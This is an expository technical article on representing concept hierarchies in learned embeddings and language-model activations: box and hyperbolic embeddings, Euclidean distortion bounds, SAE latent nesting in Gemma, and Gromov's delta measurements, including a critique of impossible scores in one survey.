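With t = 1, the gap of −1 gives 0.31 instead of 0, and moving "dog" 0.1 closer raises this to 0.34, so training can bring the boxes together. Even with smoothing, the boxes in that work overlapped heavily when training included no false pairs, and a box that had to keep a fixed volume could become extremely thin.

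Smoothing the edges does little for boxes inside other boxes. Dasgupta, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Local Identifiability in Probabilistic Box Embeddings*, address this by treating every limit as a random quantity with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail. They chose this distribution because the maximum of two such quantities has the same form, so the overlap of two Gumbel boxes is also a Gumbel box. The lower limit of the overlap changes from max(a, b) to

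β log(e^(a/β) + e^(b/β))

where β sets the amount of randomness. With β = 1 and lower limits of 0 for "animal" and 1 for "dog", this gives 1.31. Raising the limit of "animal" to 0.5 gives 1.47. Both boxes now affect the overlap, even though one contains the other.

Dasgupta and colleagues showed the difference on tree-shaped data. Any tree can be represented in one dimension as a set of nested intervals, so low scores reflect a failure of training rather than a lack of capacity. On a balanced tree of 40 nodes, they ranked candidate parents and children and scored each method by the average of 1/rank of the correct answer. In one dimension, smoothed boxes scored 0.69 and Gumbel boxes 0.97. Both reached a perfect score of 1 in two dimensions. On a random tree of 3,000 nodes, even Gumbel boxes scored only 0.27 in two dimensions.

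The table shows the WordNet results. The second column gives accuracy on Vendrov and colleagues' test, in which nearly all other pairs are available for training. The third column gives F1 for models trained only on direct links, with ten false pairs for every true one. Scores in brackets are for models trained with an added penalty on box size.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Order vectors with cosine distance | 84.2 | – |
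| Chaining known links, no learning | 88.2 | – |
| Order embeddings | 90.6 | 43.0 |
| Original boxes | 92.2 | – |
| Density order embeddings | 92.3 | – |
| Poincaré embeddings | – | 28.9 |
| Hyperbolic cones | – | 32.2 |
| Smoothed boxes | – | 45.4 (60.2) |
| Gumbel boxes | – | 51.2 (62.6) |

The scores in the last column are low for a task that a simple program could do perfectly by following the direct links upwards. If training placed the regions so that every direct link held, transitivity would also give the model every indirect pair, so the errors must come from direct links that it missed or from false pairs that it accepted. The large gain from penalizing oversized boxes suggests that false pairs were a large share of the errors.

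### Room for any hierarchy

In principle, these methods have room for far more than trees. Boratko, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Capacity and Bias of Learned Geometric Embeddings for Directed Graphs*, prove that box embeddings can represent any DAG. Order embeddings can also represent the ancestor relation of any DAG if they have enough dimensions. One construction uses a coordinate for every concept and sets it to 1 for that concept and all its descendants, and to 0 for everything else:

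| Concept | "animal" coordinate | "pet" coordinate | "dog" coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lapdog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Lapdog" has both "pet" and "dog" as parents, since we treat every lapdog as a pet, and it has no coordinate of its own. Its row is at least as large as theirs in every coordinate, while "pet" and "dog" are not ordered relative to each other. The table also resembles the code of an ideal SAE, which has one latent per concept and activates every parent's latent whenever a child's is active.

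Boratko and colleagues note that a hierarchy can be represented without regions, because ordinary Euclidean vectors can theoretically represent any graph. In experiments, the gains from hyperbolic, order and box embeddings appear only in low dimensions and diminish in higher ones, which matches Bansal and Benton's results for hyperbolic space. Other geometric models lose performance in higher dimensions, but Boratko and colleagues' variant of box embeddings, which learns how much smoothing to apply, does not.

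### WordNet in spacetime

Another kind of region comes from special relativity, where an event can influence only those events that a signal no faster than light could reach. These events form a cone opening towards the future. *Directed Graph Embeddings in Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds* (Sim et al., 2021) used spacetimes with such cones to predict links in directed graphs, and found that spacetimes with a few dimensions could match or beat curved spaces with more.

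Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Meaning*, embed 82,115 WordNet nouns in a flat spacetime with two dimensions of space and one of time. A child must lie in the future cone of its parent:

t_child − t_parent ≥ distance between them in space

With one spatial dimension, this would be an order embedding rotated by 45 degrees, because the condition is then that t + x and t − x are both at least as large for the child as for the parent.

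The algorithm first places all nouns at random points in space at time zero. It then checks each "is a" pair and, if the pair violates the condition, moves the child just far enough into the future to satisfy it. It repeats this until no violations remain. To recover the hierarchy, it takes as each noun's parent the point in its past cone separated from it by the shortest spacetime interval. In batches of 10,000 nouns, this recovered the correct chain of ancestors for about 90% of nouns. A repair step moves the remaining children next to their parents' cones, after which every chain is correct.

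The exact result holds for a simplified WordNet, in which Anabalón and colleagues kept one chain of ancestors per noun, although 2,213 nouns have more than one parent. They acknowledge that their scores are therefore not directly comparable with earlier ones. They also embedded the mammals, keeping both parents for the few that have two, after adding a rule for when to accept a second parent.

The method encodes a tree it receives as input rather than discovering one. It uses no text or activations and starts from random positions, so it should store a version of WordNet with shuffled labels just as exactly. The result shows that three dimensions are enough to encode a very large hierarchy, but an interpretability dictionary has to find the hierarchy first.

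### Half-spaces cannot nest

Each latent in an SAE already defines a region, the set of activations on which it fires. With a linear threshold such as ReLU's, latent i fires where w_i · x + b_i > 0, where w_i is its row of the encoder and b_i is its bias, so its region is a half-space. One half-space can contain another only if their boundaries are parallel.

To see why, suppose the rows for "dog" and "animal" don't point in the same direction. Then moving in some direction u raises the score for "dog" and lowers the score for "animal". From any activation where both fire, moving far enough along u turns "animal" off while "dog" stays on. This is why "dog" can fire without "animal" in the toy dictionary.

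Parallel rows avoid this, but they can represent only a chain of concepts, not a tree with separate siblings. If "animal" fires where w · x > 0.1 and "dog" where w · x > 1, then "dog" is a stronger degree of "animal". A "cat" latent with the same row would have to contain "dog" or lie inside it.

Latents with different directions can therefore be nested only if the network never produces activations that would break the nesting, or if something other than the threshold enforces it, such as the gate in Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE.

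A researcher can also read concepts from combinations of latents. Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of inputs, so hierarchy is set inclusion. A unit, in their terms, is a group of latents that must all fire, and its region is the set of inputs where they all fire. Adding a latent to a unit can only shrink its region. If the unit for "animal" is the "animal" latent alone and the unit for "dog" is the "animal" and "dog" latents together, the "dog" region must lie inside the "animal" region. An n-dimensional box is a unit of 2n latents, two for each dimension.

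Zhang and colleagues show that a single ReLU latent can separate a concept from the rest of the data only if a flat boundary can. Such a unit can separate it if the concept's convex hull, the smallest convex region around its examples, neither contains nor touches any other data. The difference matters for a child concept surrounded by its siblings, because no flat boundary can separate it from them. In two-dimensional artificial data with one such concept, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 score of 0.41, and seven latents together reached 0.89. But no unit of ReLU latents can isolate a concept whose examples wrap around other data.

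### Inclusion in Gemma's latents

Zhang and colleagues then looked for nested sets in 36 existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using 168,964 tokens from the model's vocabulary. They count one set as inside another if at least 70% of its tokens are also in the other. Where one latent's region lay inside another's, the two encoder rows were nearly perpendicular. By the half-space argument, thresholds alone can't produce such nesting, and they conclude that it comes from how the data is distributed.

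Whether one latent's region contains another's also depends on how many latents the SAE allows to fire. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the latent for a first letter, such as S, was active in 41% of the cases where a narrower latent for some of that letter's tokens fired when the SAE allowed 40 active latents. This rose to 91% with 160 active latents and 99% with 640. But with 640, the latent for one letter fired on at least half the tokens of about nine letters, so it contained other regions mainly because its own was large, and the 99% isn't evidence of a better hierarchy.

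The SAEs preserved human hierarchies of concepts poorly. For each of 1,628 concepts, including letters, two-letter prefixes and lists such as the weekdays, Zhang and colleagues took the smallest latent that fired on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. They then checked 58,104 combinations of an SAE and a nested pair of concepts, such as words starting with "st" within words starting with "s".

| Outcome for the nested pair | Share |
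|---|---|
| Child's region inside parent's | 0.8% |
| Both concepts have the same region | 39.4% |
| Neither region inside the other | 29.3% |
| Parent has no suitable latent | 30.1% |
| Parent's region inside child's | 0.4% |

The third outcome occurred for 27% of the pairs of a prefix and its first letter, but for only 1.4% when a random subset of the letter's tokens replaced the prefix, so it isn't just noise. The latents for letters tend to respond when their letter is near the start of a word, even if it isn't first. Words starting with "tw" therefore fall under both T and W, although the human hierarchy puts them only under T. In one SAE, the smallest region that covered them was the one for W.

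Feature absorption in these SAEs occurred where two regions had this same kind of overlap, not where a child's region lay inside its parent's. Among 7,067 latents that fired in place of a letter's main latent on some tokens, none had a region inside the main latent's region, and about half of the tokens they fired on didn't start with the letter. One latent that replaced the main S latent on "stasis" also fired on "estanding", so it represented "st" anywhere in a word.

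Some overlaps between latents are themselves meaningful concepts. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of latents that fired together far more often than chance. For 31% of the pairs, a language model wrote a short rule that described the shared tokens well. For example, a latent for ancient names and another for words meaning "outdated" overlapped on words such as "ancient" and "fossil". Boxes also combine concepts by overlapping. However, the test covered only isolated tokens.

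Starting from the latents instead of a human hierarchy gave better results, but only when the containing latent was narrow. Each latent that lay inside another was paired with the smallest latent that contained it, and each pair was tested for an "is a kind of" relation. When the containing latent fired on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs passed, including latents for Reuters and CNN inside one for news media. When it fired on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% passed. These broad latents were the containers in 87% of all pairs.

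## How much Euclidean space distorts a tree

The main theoretical argument for hyperbolic space is that two hyperbolic dimensions can reproduce the distances in any tree almost perfectly, while Euclidean space can't, however many dimensions it has (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018, *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*). This is true, but it doesn't establish how large the Euclidean error is. In a space as wide as a language model's residual stream, the unavoidable error is small, and it disappears if squared distance, rather than distance, represents path length.

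### Distortion

The distance between two nodes of a tree is the number of edges on the path between them. Sarkar (2011), in *Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane*, measures how badly an embedding changes these distances with the product of two factors:

distortion = max(tree distance / embedded distance) × max(embedded distance / tree distance)

Each maximum runs over all pairs of nodes, so the first factor is the worst shrinkage and the second is the worst stretch. Doubling every embedded distance halves the first factor and doubles the second, so the overall scale doesn't affect the distortion. A distortion of 1 means the embedded distances are all proportional to the tree distances.

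Some trees with only four nodes can't be embedded in Euclidean space without distorting distances. Suppose "animal" has the children "dog", "cat" and "owl", each one step from "animal" and two steps from the others. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif et al., 2019) points out that "animal" would have to lie halfway between "dog" and "cat", and also halfway between "dog" and "owl", which would put "cat" and "owl" at the same point. The embedding with the least distortion puts the children at the corners of an equilateral triangle with "animal" at its center. The children are then 1.73 apart instead of 2, so the distortion is 2/1.73, or 1.15. With more children, and enough dimensions to spread them out, the distortion rises towards √2.

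### Any tree fits in the hyperbolic plane

Sarkar proves that every finite tree has an embedding in the hyperbolic plane with distortion below 1 + ε, for any positive ε. The construction places the root anywhere and puts its children in separate cones around it. It then puts each child's own children in separate cones around that child, avoiding the cone that leads back to the root. All edges keep their correct relative lengths, so the only errors are between nodes that don't share an edge, where the straight route is shorter than the path along the edges.

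In hyperbolic space, cutting a corner saves at most a fixed amount, which depends on the angle between the edges and not on their length. Making every edge longer therefore makes the saving a smaller share of the path. For the four-node tree, with 120 degrees between the children, it is about 0.29 once the edges are long:

| Length of each edge | Path between two children | Direct distance | Distortion |
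|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.79 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.71 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 20 | 19.71 | 1.015 |

In the Euclidean plane, the distortion of this arrangement is 1.15 at every scale.

### The floor in Euclidean space

*The metrical interpretation of superreflexivity in Banach spaces* (Bourgain, 1986) showed that embedding a complete binary tree of depth h in Euclidean space causes distortion at least on the order of √(log h), in any number of dimensions.

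*The Euclidean Distortion of Complete Binary Trees* (Linial and Saks, 2003) gives a short proof based on groups of four nodes called forks. A fork has a node u, a node v below it, and two tips, w and w′, on different branches below v. The node v is equally far from the other three. To keep the distances from u to w and w′ correct, an embedding has to put each tip almost on a straight line with u and v. The two tips then end up close together, although they are far apart in the tree.

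The embedding can separate the tips only by bending the paths at v. Linial and Saks prove that a path can't bend sharply at every scale. Forks come in about log h sizes, and the squared bend, averaged over all forks, is at most on the order of 1/log h. So at least one fork has tips that are too close together by a factor of about √(log h).

A complete binary tree with n nodes has a depth of about log₂ n, so the bound in terms of nodes is √(log log n). Matoušek proved the matching upper bound, that any tree with n nodes fits into Euclidean space with distortion of this order if the number of dimensions is unlimited.

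For the 82,115 nouns in WordNet, treated as a tree, √(log₂ log₂ n) is about 2. The theorems leave out constant factors, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The value also grows very slowly with n, reaching 3 only when the tree has 2⁵¹² nodes, or about 10¹⁵⁴.

### The cost of too few dimensions

The distortion can be much larger when the number of dimensions is small. Gupta proved in *Embedding tree metrics into low-dimensional Euclidean spaces* (2000) that a tree with L leaves can be embedded in d dimensions with a distortion of roughly L^(1/(d−1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Since a tree with n nodes has at most n leaves, n^(1/(d−1)) is also an upper bound, up to the same factors.

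A star, in which one parent has all the other nodes as children, shows that the bound can't be improved much. The children are two steps apart, so if no distance shrinks, balls of radius 1 around them don't overlap. These balls must all fit into one large ball around the parent, so its radius must grow roughly as n^(1/d).

The table shows both expressions for n = 82,115. The last row is the width of the residual stream in Gemma-2-2B.

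| Dimensions d | Upper bound, n^(1/(d−1)) | Needed for a star, n^(1/d) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82,115 | 287 |
| 5 | 16.9 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| 2,304 | 1.005 | 1.005 |

The first upper bound is far too high for trees whose edges all have the same length. *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* (Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues, 2003) proves that such trees can be embedded in the plane with a distortion of about √n, which is 287 here. For a fan of √n paths, each √n long, the paper gives an embedding with a distortion of only about n^(5/12), or 112.

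The table shows how quickly the extra distortion from having few dimensions disappears as dimensions are added. This is consistent with Bansal and Benton's replication, in which Euclidean embeddings of WordNet caught up with hyperbolic ones at about 50 dimensions. The 1.005 in the last row doesn't mean the tree fits almost perfectly, because the figures leave out constants and a minimum distortion of order √(log log n) remains in every dimension.

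### An exact alternative

All of these theorems concern embeddings in which distance represents path length. If squared distance represents path length instead, Euclidean space can represent any tree exactly. Each edge gets its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and each node is the sum of the edge vectors between it and the root. Coenen and colleagues call this a Pythagorean embedding. Layer and Rhodes (2016) use the same construction for evolutionary trees in *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings*, where an edge of length w gets a vector of length √w.

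Take a binary tree with seven nodes and six edges:

| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| animal | 0 |
| mammal | e₁ |
| bird | e₂ |
| dog | e₁ + e₃ |
| cat | e₁ + e₄ |
| owl | e₂ + e₅ |
| duck | e₂ + e₆ |

The difference between "dog" and "cat" is e₃ − e₄, whose squared length is 2, and the path between them has two edges. The difference between "dog" and "owl" is e₁ + e₃ − e₂ − e₅, whose squared length is 4, and the path between them has four edges. The edges that two nodes share cancel, and by Pythagoras's theorem each remaining edge adds 1 to the squared length.

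Without squaring the distances, the same arrangement has a distortion of 2. Neighbors are 1 apart, as they should be, but "dog" and "owl" are 2 apart instead of 4. In general, the distortion is the square root of the longest path's length. A binary tree with 65,535 nodes has a longest path of 30 edges and therefore a distortion of about 5.5, so edge vectors are not the best choice if unsquared distances matter.

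Coenen and colleagues prove that for any exponent below 2, some star has no exact embedding. The children in a star all lie at distance 1 from their parent, so if there are enough of them, at least two must be at a distance close to √2 or less. Raising that distance to a power below 2 then gives less than the required path length of 2.

Squared distance is also a natural measure for an SAE because the reconstruction loss penalizes it. Reconstructing "dog" as "cat" would give a squared error of 2, and reconstructing it as "owl" would give 4. The layers of a network take dot products with the residual stream, and here the dot product of two concepts is the number of edges their paths from the root share, which is 1 for "dog" and "cat" and 0 for "dog" and "owl".

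The edge vectors make up an ordinary linear dictionary. Each edge vector is the atom for the concept at its lower end, so e₃ is the "dog" atom. Adding one more perpendicular atom, for "animal", to every concept shifts all the points equally and leaves the distances unchanged. "Dog" is then the sum of the atoms for "animal", "mammal" and "dog", so its code has a 1 for itself and for every ancestor. These codes follow the same rule as the order embedding that can represent any DAG, and each refinement is perpendicular to its parent, as in Park and colleagues' theory.

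### Fitting the tree into a real model

Layer and Rhodes prove that the n nodes in an exact version always span n − 1 dimensions, so 82,115 nouns would need 82,114 dimensions, about 36 times the width of Gemma-2-2B.

An approximate version fits easily, because random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02. Coenen and colleagues therefore replace the perpendicular vectors with random ones. For a path of m edges in d dimensions, the squared distance then averages m, with a standard deviation of m√(2/d). (The paper gives a different formula, but this one follows from its construction.) At d = 2,304, the standard deviation is about 3% of the mean, so a path of 20 edges gives a squared distance of about 20 ± 0.6. Even the worst of the 3.4 billion pairs of nouns should be off by only about 20%.

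The active atoms can also be identified from the code. If a concept and its ancestors use ten atoms, the dot product of their sum with an inactive atom's direction is typically within 0.07 of zero, while the dot product with an active atom's direction is near 1. A threshold of 0.5 separates active from inactive atoms almost without error.

A real activation contains much more than one noun and its ancestors. With 80 active atoms of equal strength, the noise rises to 0.19, and the same threshold would wrongly turn on about 300 of the 82,115 latents. Superposition normally causes such errors, whether or not the space is curved, and trained directions and a better encoder can reduce them.

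There is some evidence that networks use squared distance in this way. Hewitt and Manning found that after a single linear map, the squared distance between two words' vectors in the language model BERT roughly matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's parse tree. In one possible explanation, described in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), the difference between two words' vectors encodes their grammatical relation, much as an edge vector would. The match isn't exact, since Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length of an edge varied from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the relation, when every edge should have the same length.

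*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) argues that Euclidean probes may underestimate this structure because they are incapable of modeling trees. That claim is too strong for probes that use squared distance, which can represent the parse tree of a 30-word sentence exactly in 29 dimensions. A hyperbolic probe may still do better with fewer dimensions, or when the geometry of the network's representations is closer to hyperbolic.

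### The price of hyperbolic coordinates

Hyperbolic space can represent a tree in fewer dimensions than Euclidean space, but the coordinates need more digits. De Sa and colleagues give a formula for the edge length that guarantees a chosen distortion in Sarkar's construction. For a binary tree and a distortion of 1.1, each edge has to be about 14 units long. In the Poincaré ball, a point at distance r from the center lies only about 2e^(−r) from the boundary, so the number of bits needed grows in proportion to the distance. In Euclidean space it grows only with the logarithm.

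To embed WordNet in hyperbolic space, De Sa and colleagues needed almost 500 bits per number in two dimensions, but only 32 in ten. The number of bits grows in proportion to the longest path in the tree, but only with the logarithm of the largest number of neighbors any node has. Extra dimensions help with nodes that have many children, but do little for long chains. Hyperbolic space is therefore best suited to short, bushy hierarchies.

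Mishne, Wan and colleagues (2022) calculate in *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning* that standard 64-bit numbers can represent points in the Poincaré ball only up to a distance of about 38 from the center. Beyond that, the computer rounds a point's length to 1, which puts it on the boundary. A tree with 14-unit edges therefore has room for only two levels below the root.

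The Lorentz model reaches its limit earlier, at a distance of about 19. Its coordinates must satisfy an equation in which two squares differ by 1, and at that distance the squares are around 10¹⁶, so the 1 is lost in rounding. Computations can continue past this point, but we can't check that the result still lies in the space. The Poincaré ball loses most of its advantage during training, because beyond a distance of about 19 a typical gradient step is smaller than the rounding error and the point stops moving.

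Mishne and colleagues propose storing each point as an ordinary Euclidean vector and converting it to hyperbolic space when needed. This avoids both the boundary and the vanishing steps, and it gave better tree embeddings than either standard model. But it can't eliminate the need for precision because, as De Sa and colleagues note, b bits can distinguish at most 2^b points in any coordinate system, while the volume to cover grows exponentially with distance.

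Researchers also disagree about which standard model is more stable. *GGBall* (2025) measured the error from converting points to each model's coordinates and back. The error was around 10⁻¹⁵ in the Poincaré ball but became extremely large in the Lorentz model in high dimensions.

These limits are tighter at the 16-bit precision that language models commonly use. *sHGCN* (2025) shows that one common 16-bit format pushes any vector longer than 5, about a third of one 14-unit edge, to the boundary of the Lorentz model. Higher precision is possible, but *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* (2025) notes that earlier constructions rely on arithmetic that graphics processors don't support. It develops an alternative that runs on them.

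### When low distortion matters

Low distortion helps only if the task depends on plain distances. De Sa and colleagues compared hyperbolic embeddings with PCA, a standard linear method, on two trees. They measured the average relative error in distance, where 0 is perfect, and mean average precision (MAP), which is 1 if every node's neighbors in the tree are also its closest points in the embedding.

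| Tree | Hyperbolic error | PCA error | Hyperbolic MAP | PCA MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree, 40 nodes | 0.013 | 0.496 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Evolutionary tree of mosses, 344 nodes | 0.006 | 0.746 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

PCA is much worse by the first measure, yet it identifies every node's neighbors perfectly. Edge vectors would behave the same way. They put neighbors at distance 1 and all other nodes at √2 or more, so their MAP is 1. But on a balanced 40-node tree with three children per parent, their average error would be 0.48, because the first measure uses unsquared distances.

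The distortion argument is therefore strongest when dimensions are scarce, as in a two-dimensional map of concepts or a small subspace that has to hold a deep tree. It could also apply at any width if a network needed plain distances proportional to path lengths. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions has room for a hierarchy as large as WordNet's without curvature, so at that width the case for a hyperbolic dictionary must rest on how networks arrange their activations.

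## How tree-like the activations of language models are

Hyperbolic methods assume that the distances between the points they represent are roughly those of a tree. Researchers have tested this on language models by computing a score called Gromov's delta from the distances between activations, or by training hyperbolic and Euclidean probes on the same activations and comparing the results. Neither test has shown that activations form a rich tree, and some activations form circles and other shapes that no tree matches.

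### Gromov's delta

Any four points a, b, c and d can form two pairs in three ways. Adding the distances within the pairs gives three sums:

d(a, b) + d(c, d)

d(a, c) + d(b, d)

d(a, d) + d(b, c)

Delta (δ) is half the difference between the largest and second-largest sums. It is always zero in a tree, because any four nodes are connected like the four ends of a letter H. Two of the three pairings cross the middle bar twice, so their sums are equal, and the third sum is never larger.

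Suppose "animal" is one step from each of its children, "dog", "cat" and "owl", so any two children are two steps apart. There are three ways to split these four words into two pairs. Each pairs "animal" with one child, at distance 1, and the other two children with each other, at distance 2, so the distances always add up to 3. δ is half the difference between the two largest sums, so here it is 0. In a square with sides of length 1, the two pairings along the sides each give a sum of 2 and the pairing along the diagonals gives 2.83, so δ is 0.41.

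The δ of a larger set is the largest δ among all its groups of four points, and researchers often estimate it from a sample. Doubling the sides of a square doubles its δ, so Euclidean space as a whole has no finite δ, as *From Trees to Continuous Embeddings and Back* (2020) notes. To compare sets of different sizes, researchers divide δ by the diameter, the largest distance in the set. For a square, this gives 0.293, or 0.586 when researchers use 2δ.

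No set of points in Euclidean space can score higher than the square. Call the two distances in the largest sum p and q, with p at least as long as q, and call the second-largest sum M. The triangle inequality gives M ≥ p, so δ is at most q/2. Ptolemy's inequality, which holds for any four points in Euclidean space, limits pq to the sum of the products of the other two pairs. Neither product can exceed M²/4, so M ≥ √(2pq) and

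δ ≤ (p + q − √(2pq)) / 2

If q is less than half of p, the triangle inequality keeps δ below p/4. Otherwise the expression is largest when q = p, where it equals (1 − 1/√2)p, or about 0.293p. Since p can't exceed the diameter, the score can't exceed 0.293. For non-Euclidean distances, the triangle inequality still limits δ to at most half the diameter.

### Token embeddings and HypLoRA

Yang and colleagues measured 2δ/diameter as part of their case for fine-tuning language models in hyperbolic space. They treated each prompt's token embeddings, taken before the first layer, as a set of points and averaged the scores over four sets of math problems. An earlier workshop paper by Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024), *Enhancing LLM Complex Reasoning Capability through Hyperbolic Geometry*, also covers the final layer. The table gives the range across the four sets.

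| Model | Token embeddings | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.08–0.10 | 0.30–0.34 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.08–0.10 | 0.27–0.30 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.11–0.12 | 0.27–0.31 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.06–0.08 | 0.23–0.26 |

Both papers interpret the low scores as signs of a tree-like structure, comparing them with 0 for a tree and 0.99 for a sphere. But the sphere's score is based on distances along its surface and can reach 1, while the embeddings' scores are based on straight-line distances and can't exceed 0.586. The final layer of LLaMA-7B scores more than half of that lower maximum. The workshop paper also gives 0.14 for points in hyperbolic space, which is designed for trees, so all four sets of token embeddings score as more tree-like than those points.

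These scores motivated HypLoRA, a variant of the common fine-tuning method LoRA. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a small learned correction, so the output for an input x becomes Wx + BAx, where A and B are narrow matrices. HypLoRA maps x into hyperbolic space, applies BA there and maps the result back. It beat LoRA on arithmetic problems for all six models that Yang and colleagues tested, by 0.5 points (LLaMA-13B) to 7.5 points (Qwen2.5-7B).

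The gains are not evidence of a tree, because the detour through hyperbolic space changes only the length of the correction. Yang and colleagues approximate the new correction as

BAx · (1 + ‖x‖² / 6K)

where −1/K is the curvature. The exact version also points in the same direction as BAx. An ordinary adapter with a suitable length-dependent factor could therefore make the same corrections without any reference to hyperbolic space. The factor may be useful because rarer tokens tend to have longer embeddings, but rarity is not the same as depth in a concept tree.

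### Impossible scores in the Hyperbolicity Atlas

In a much larger survey, *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, a different group (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) computed δ/diameter, without the doubling, at every layer of ten open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used prompts from four benchmarks and sampled 2,000 groups of four tokens for each prompt and layer, which gave 818,904 measurements.

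Their main finding is that final layers are more tree-like than middle layers in every combination of model and benchmark. The table shows the medians for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Prompts | Embedding layer | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

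None of these medians is possible. The survey uses Euclidean distances, for which the score can't exceed 0.293, but its lowest reported median is 0.310. Eleven of the twelve medians in the table also exceed 0.5, the limit for any distances that obey the triangle inequality. An unreported doubling of δ would raise the Euclidean limit to 0.586, but ten of the twelve would still exceed it.

A wrong constant factor is also an unlikely explanation. If the middle layers were at the Euclidean maximum, nearly every prompt would have to contain four tokens that form an almost perfect square, with diagonals as long as the largest distance in the prompt. The atlas's final-layer scores also disagree with the earlier ones in the workshop paper. The atlas gives medians of 0.405 to 0.448 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while the workshop paper gives 0.23 to 0.26 for LLaMA3-8B. Doubling the atlas's medians would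 raise them to between 0.81 and 0.90. The models and prompts aren't identical, but the gap is large.

The paper doesn't link to its code, and a search in December 2026 found neither code nor a correction. The numbers are therefore unexplained and can't support the paper's conclusions about layers. They also can't support its most interesting comparison, in which code prompts had a median of 0.438 in the final layer of a Qwen model specialized for code and 0.676 in the general model. If the error preserved the order of the scores, the code model would still have the lower median, but there is no way to tell whether it did.

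### Random points score as a star

Even a correct low score can be weak evidence of hierarchy, because random points in high dimensions also score low. If points in 4,096 dimensions have every coordinate drawn independently from the same bell curve, the squared distance between two of them is a sum of 4,096 independent terms whose fluctuations largely cancel. The distances therefore vary by only about 1/√(2 × 4,096), or 1.1%, so all three sums are almost equal, as they are for the leaves of a star.

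For unstructured points in 4,096 dimensions, the largest δ among 1,000 random groups of four is about 2% of the diameter, which gives a doubled score of about 0.04. LLaMA3-8B's token embeddings, which also have 4,096 dimensions, score 0.06 to 0.08. Unstructured points would therefore look slightly more tree-like than the real embeddings.

A low δ guarantees that some tree fits the distances. *Average Gromov hyperbolicity and the Parisi ansatz* (2019) proves a version of this for the average δ. But the tree can be a star, which contains no information about which points are more general.

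The score can also penalize a real hierarchy, because edge vectors match a tree's path lengths only in squared distance, while δ uses plain distances. Suppose ten concepts form a chain, each a kind of the one before, and are stored with edge vectors. For the concepts at depths 0, 4, 5 and 9, the distances are 2, 1 and 2 between neighbors, √5 between concepts two places apart in this list, and 3 between the ends. The three sums are 4, 4 and 4.47, so δ is 0.24 and the doubled score is 0.16.

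| Set of points | 2δ/diameter |
|---|---|
| Any tree, measured by path length | 0 |
| Random points in 4,096 dimensions | about 0.04 |
| Token embeddings of LLaMA3-8B | 0.06–0.08 |
| Random points in 1,000 dimensions | about 0.08 |
| Chain of ten concepts stored with edge vectors | 0.16 |
| Final layer of LLaMA3-8B | 0.23–0.26 |
| Seven points evenly spaced on a circle | 0.40 |
| Square | 0.586 |

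The rise in the score from the token embeddings to the final layer is just as hard to interpret. Random points score higher in fewer dimensions, so the score may rise only because the final layer's activations spread over fewer directions. A single token far from all the others lowers the score, because it raises the diameter without raising δ much.

*Computational Tools for Evaluating Phylogenetic and Hierarchical Clustering Trees* (2010) proposed using δ to decide whether a tree or a Euclidean picture suits a set of points better. It described δ's dependence on dimension as obvious and noted that the distribution of δ for random data was unknown, so the need for a baseline is not new. Yang and colleagues checked that when a small neural network embeds graphs in Euclidean space, the δ of the embeddings rises with the δ of the original graph, but they give no δ for a random cloud of points.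 A fair control would use random points with the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings.

Even with a better baseline, the tokens of a math problem would be a poor test of whether concepts form a tree. They are mostly numbers, function words and everyday nouns, and there is no reason to expect them to form a taxonomy. The coarse-to-fine arrangement that Nava and Wyart derive from word co-occurrence applies to vectors for related concepts, so a test of concept trees would have to measure those vectors.

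### Hyperbolic probes

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* compared two probes that try to recover a sentence's parse tree from BERT's activations. The Euclidean probe, from Hewitt and Manning, predicts the number of steps between two words in the tree from the squared distance between their linearly transformed activations. The Poincaré probe maps the words into a 64-dimensional Poincaré ball and uses squared hyperbolic distance instead. BERT dates from 2018 and is small by current standards, but the comparison had good controls.

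The scores give the percentage of links in the parse tree that each probe recovered.

| Input | Euclidean probe | Poincaré probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| Word positions only | 48.9 | 45.7 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 |

The first two rows are controls that contain little or no information about syntax. The Poincaré probe did slightly worse on them, so it wasn't simply better at producing trees from any input. Its advantage on BERT was larger for long sentences and for probes with few dimensions. As the researchers brought the curvature closer to zero, its scores approached those of the Euclidean probe.

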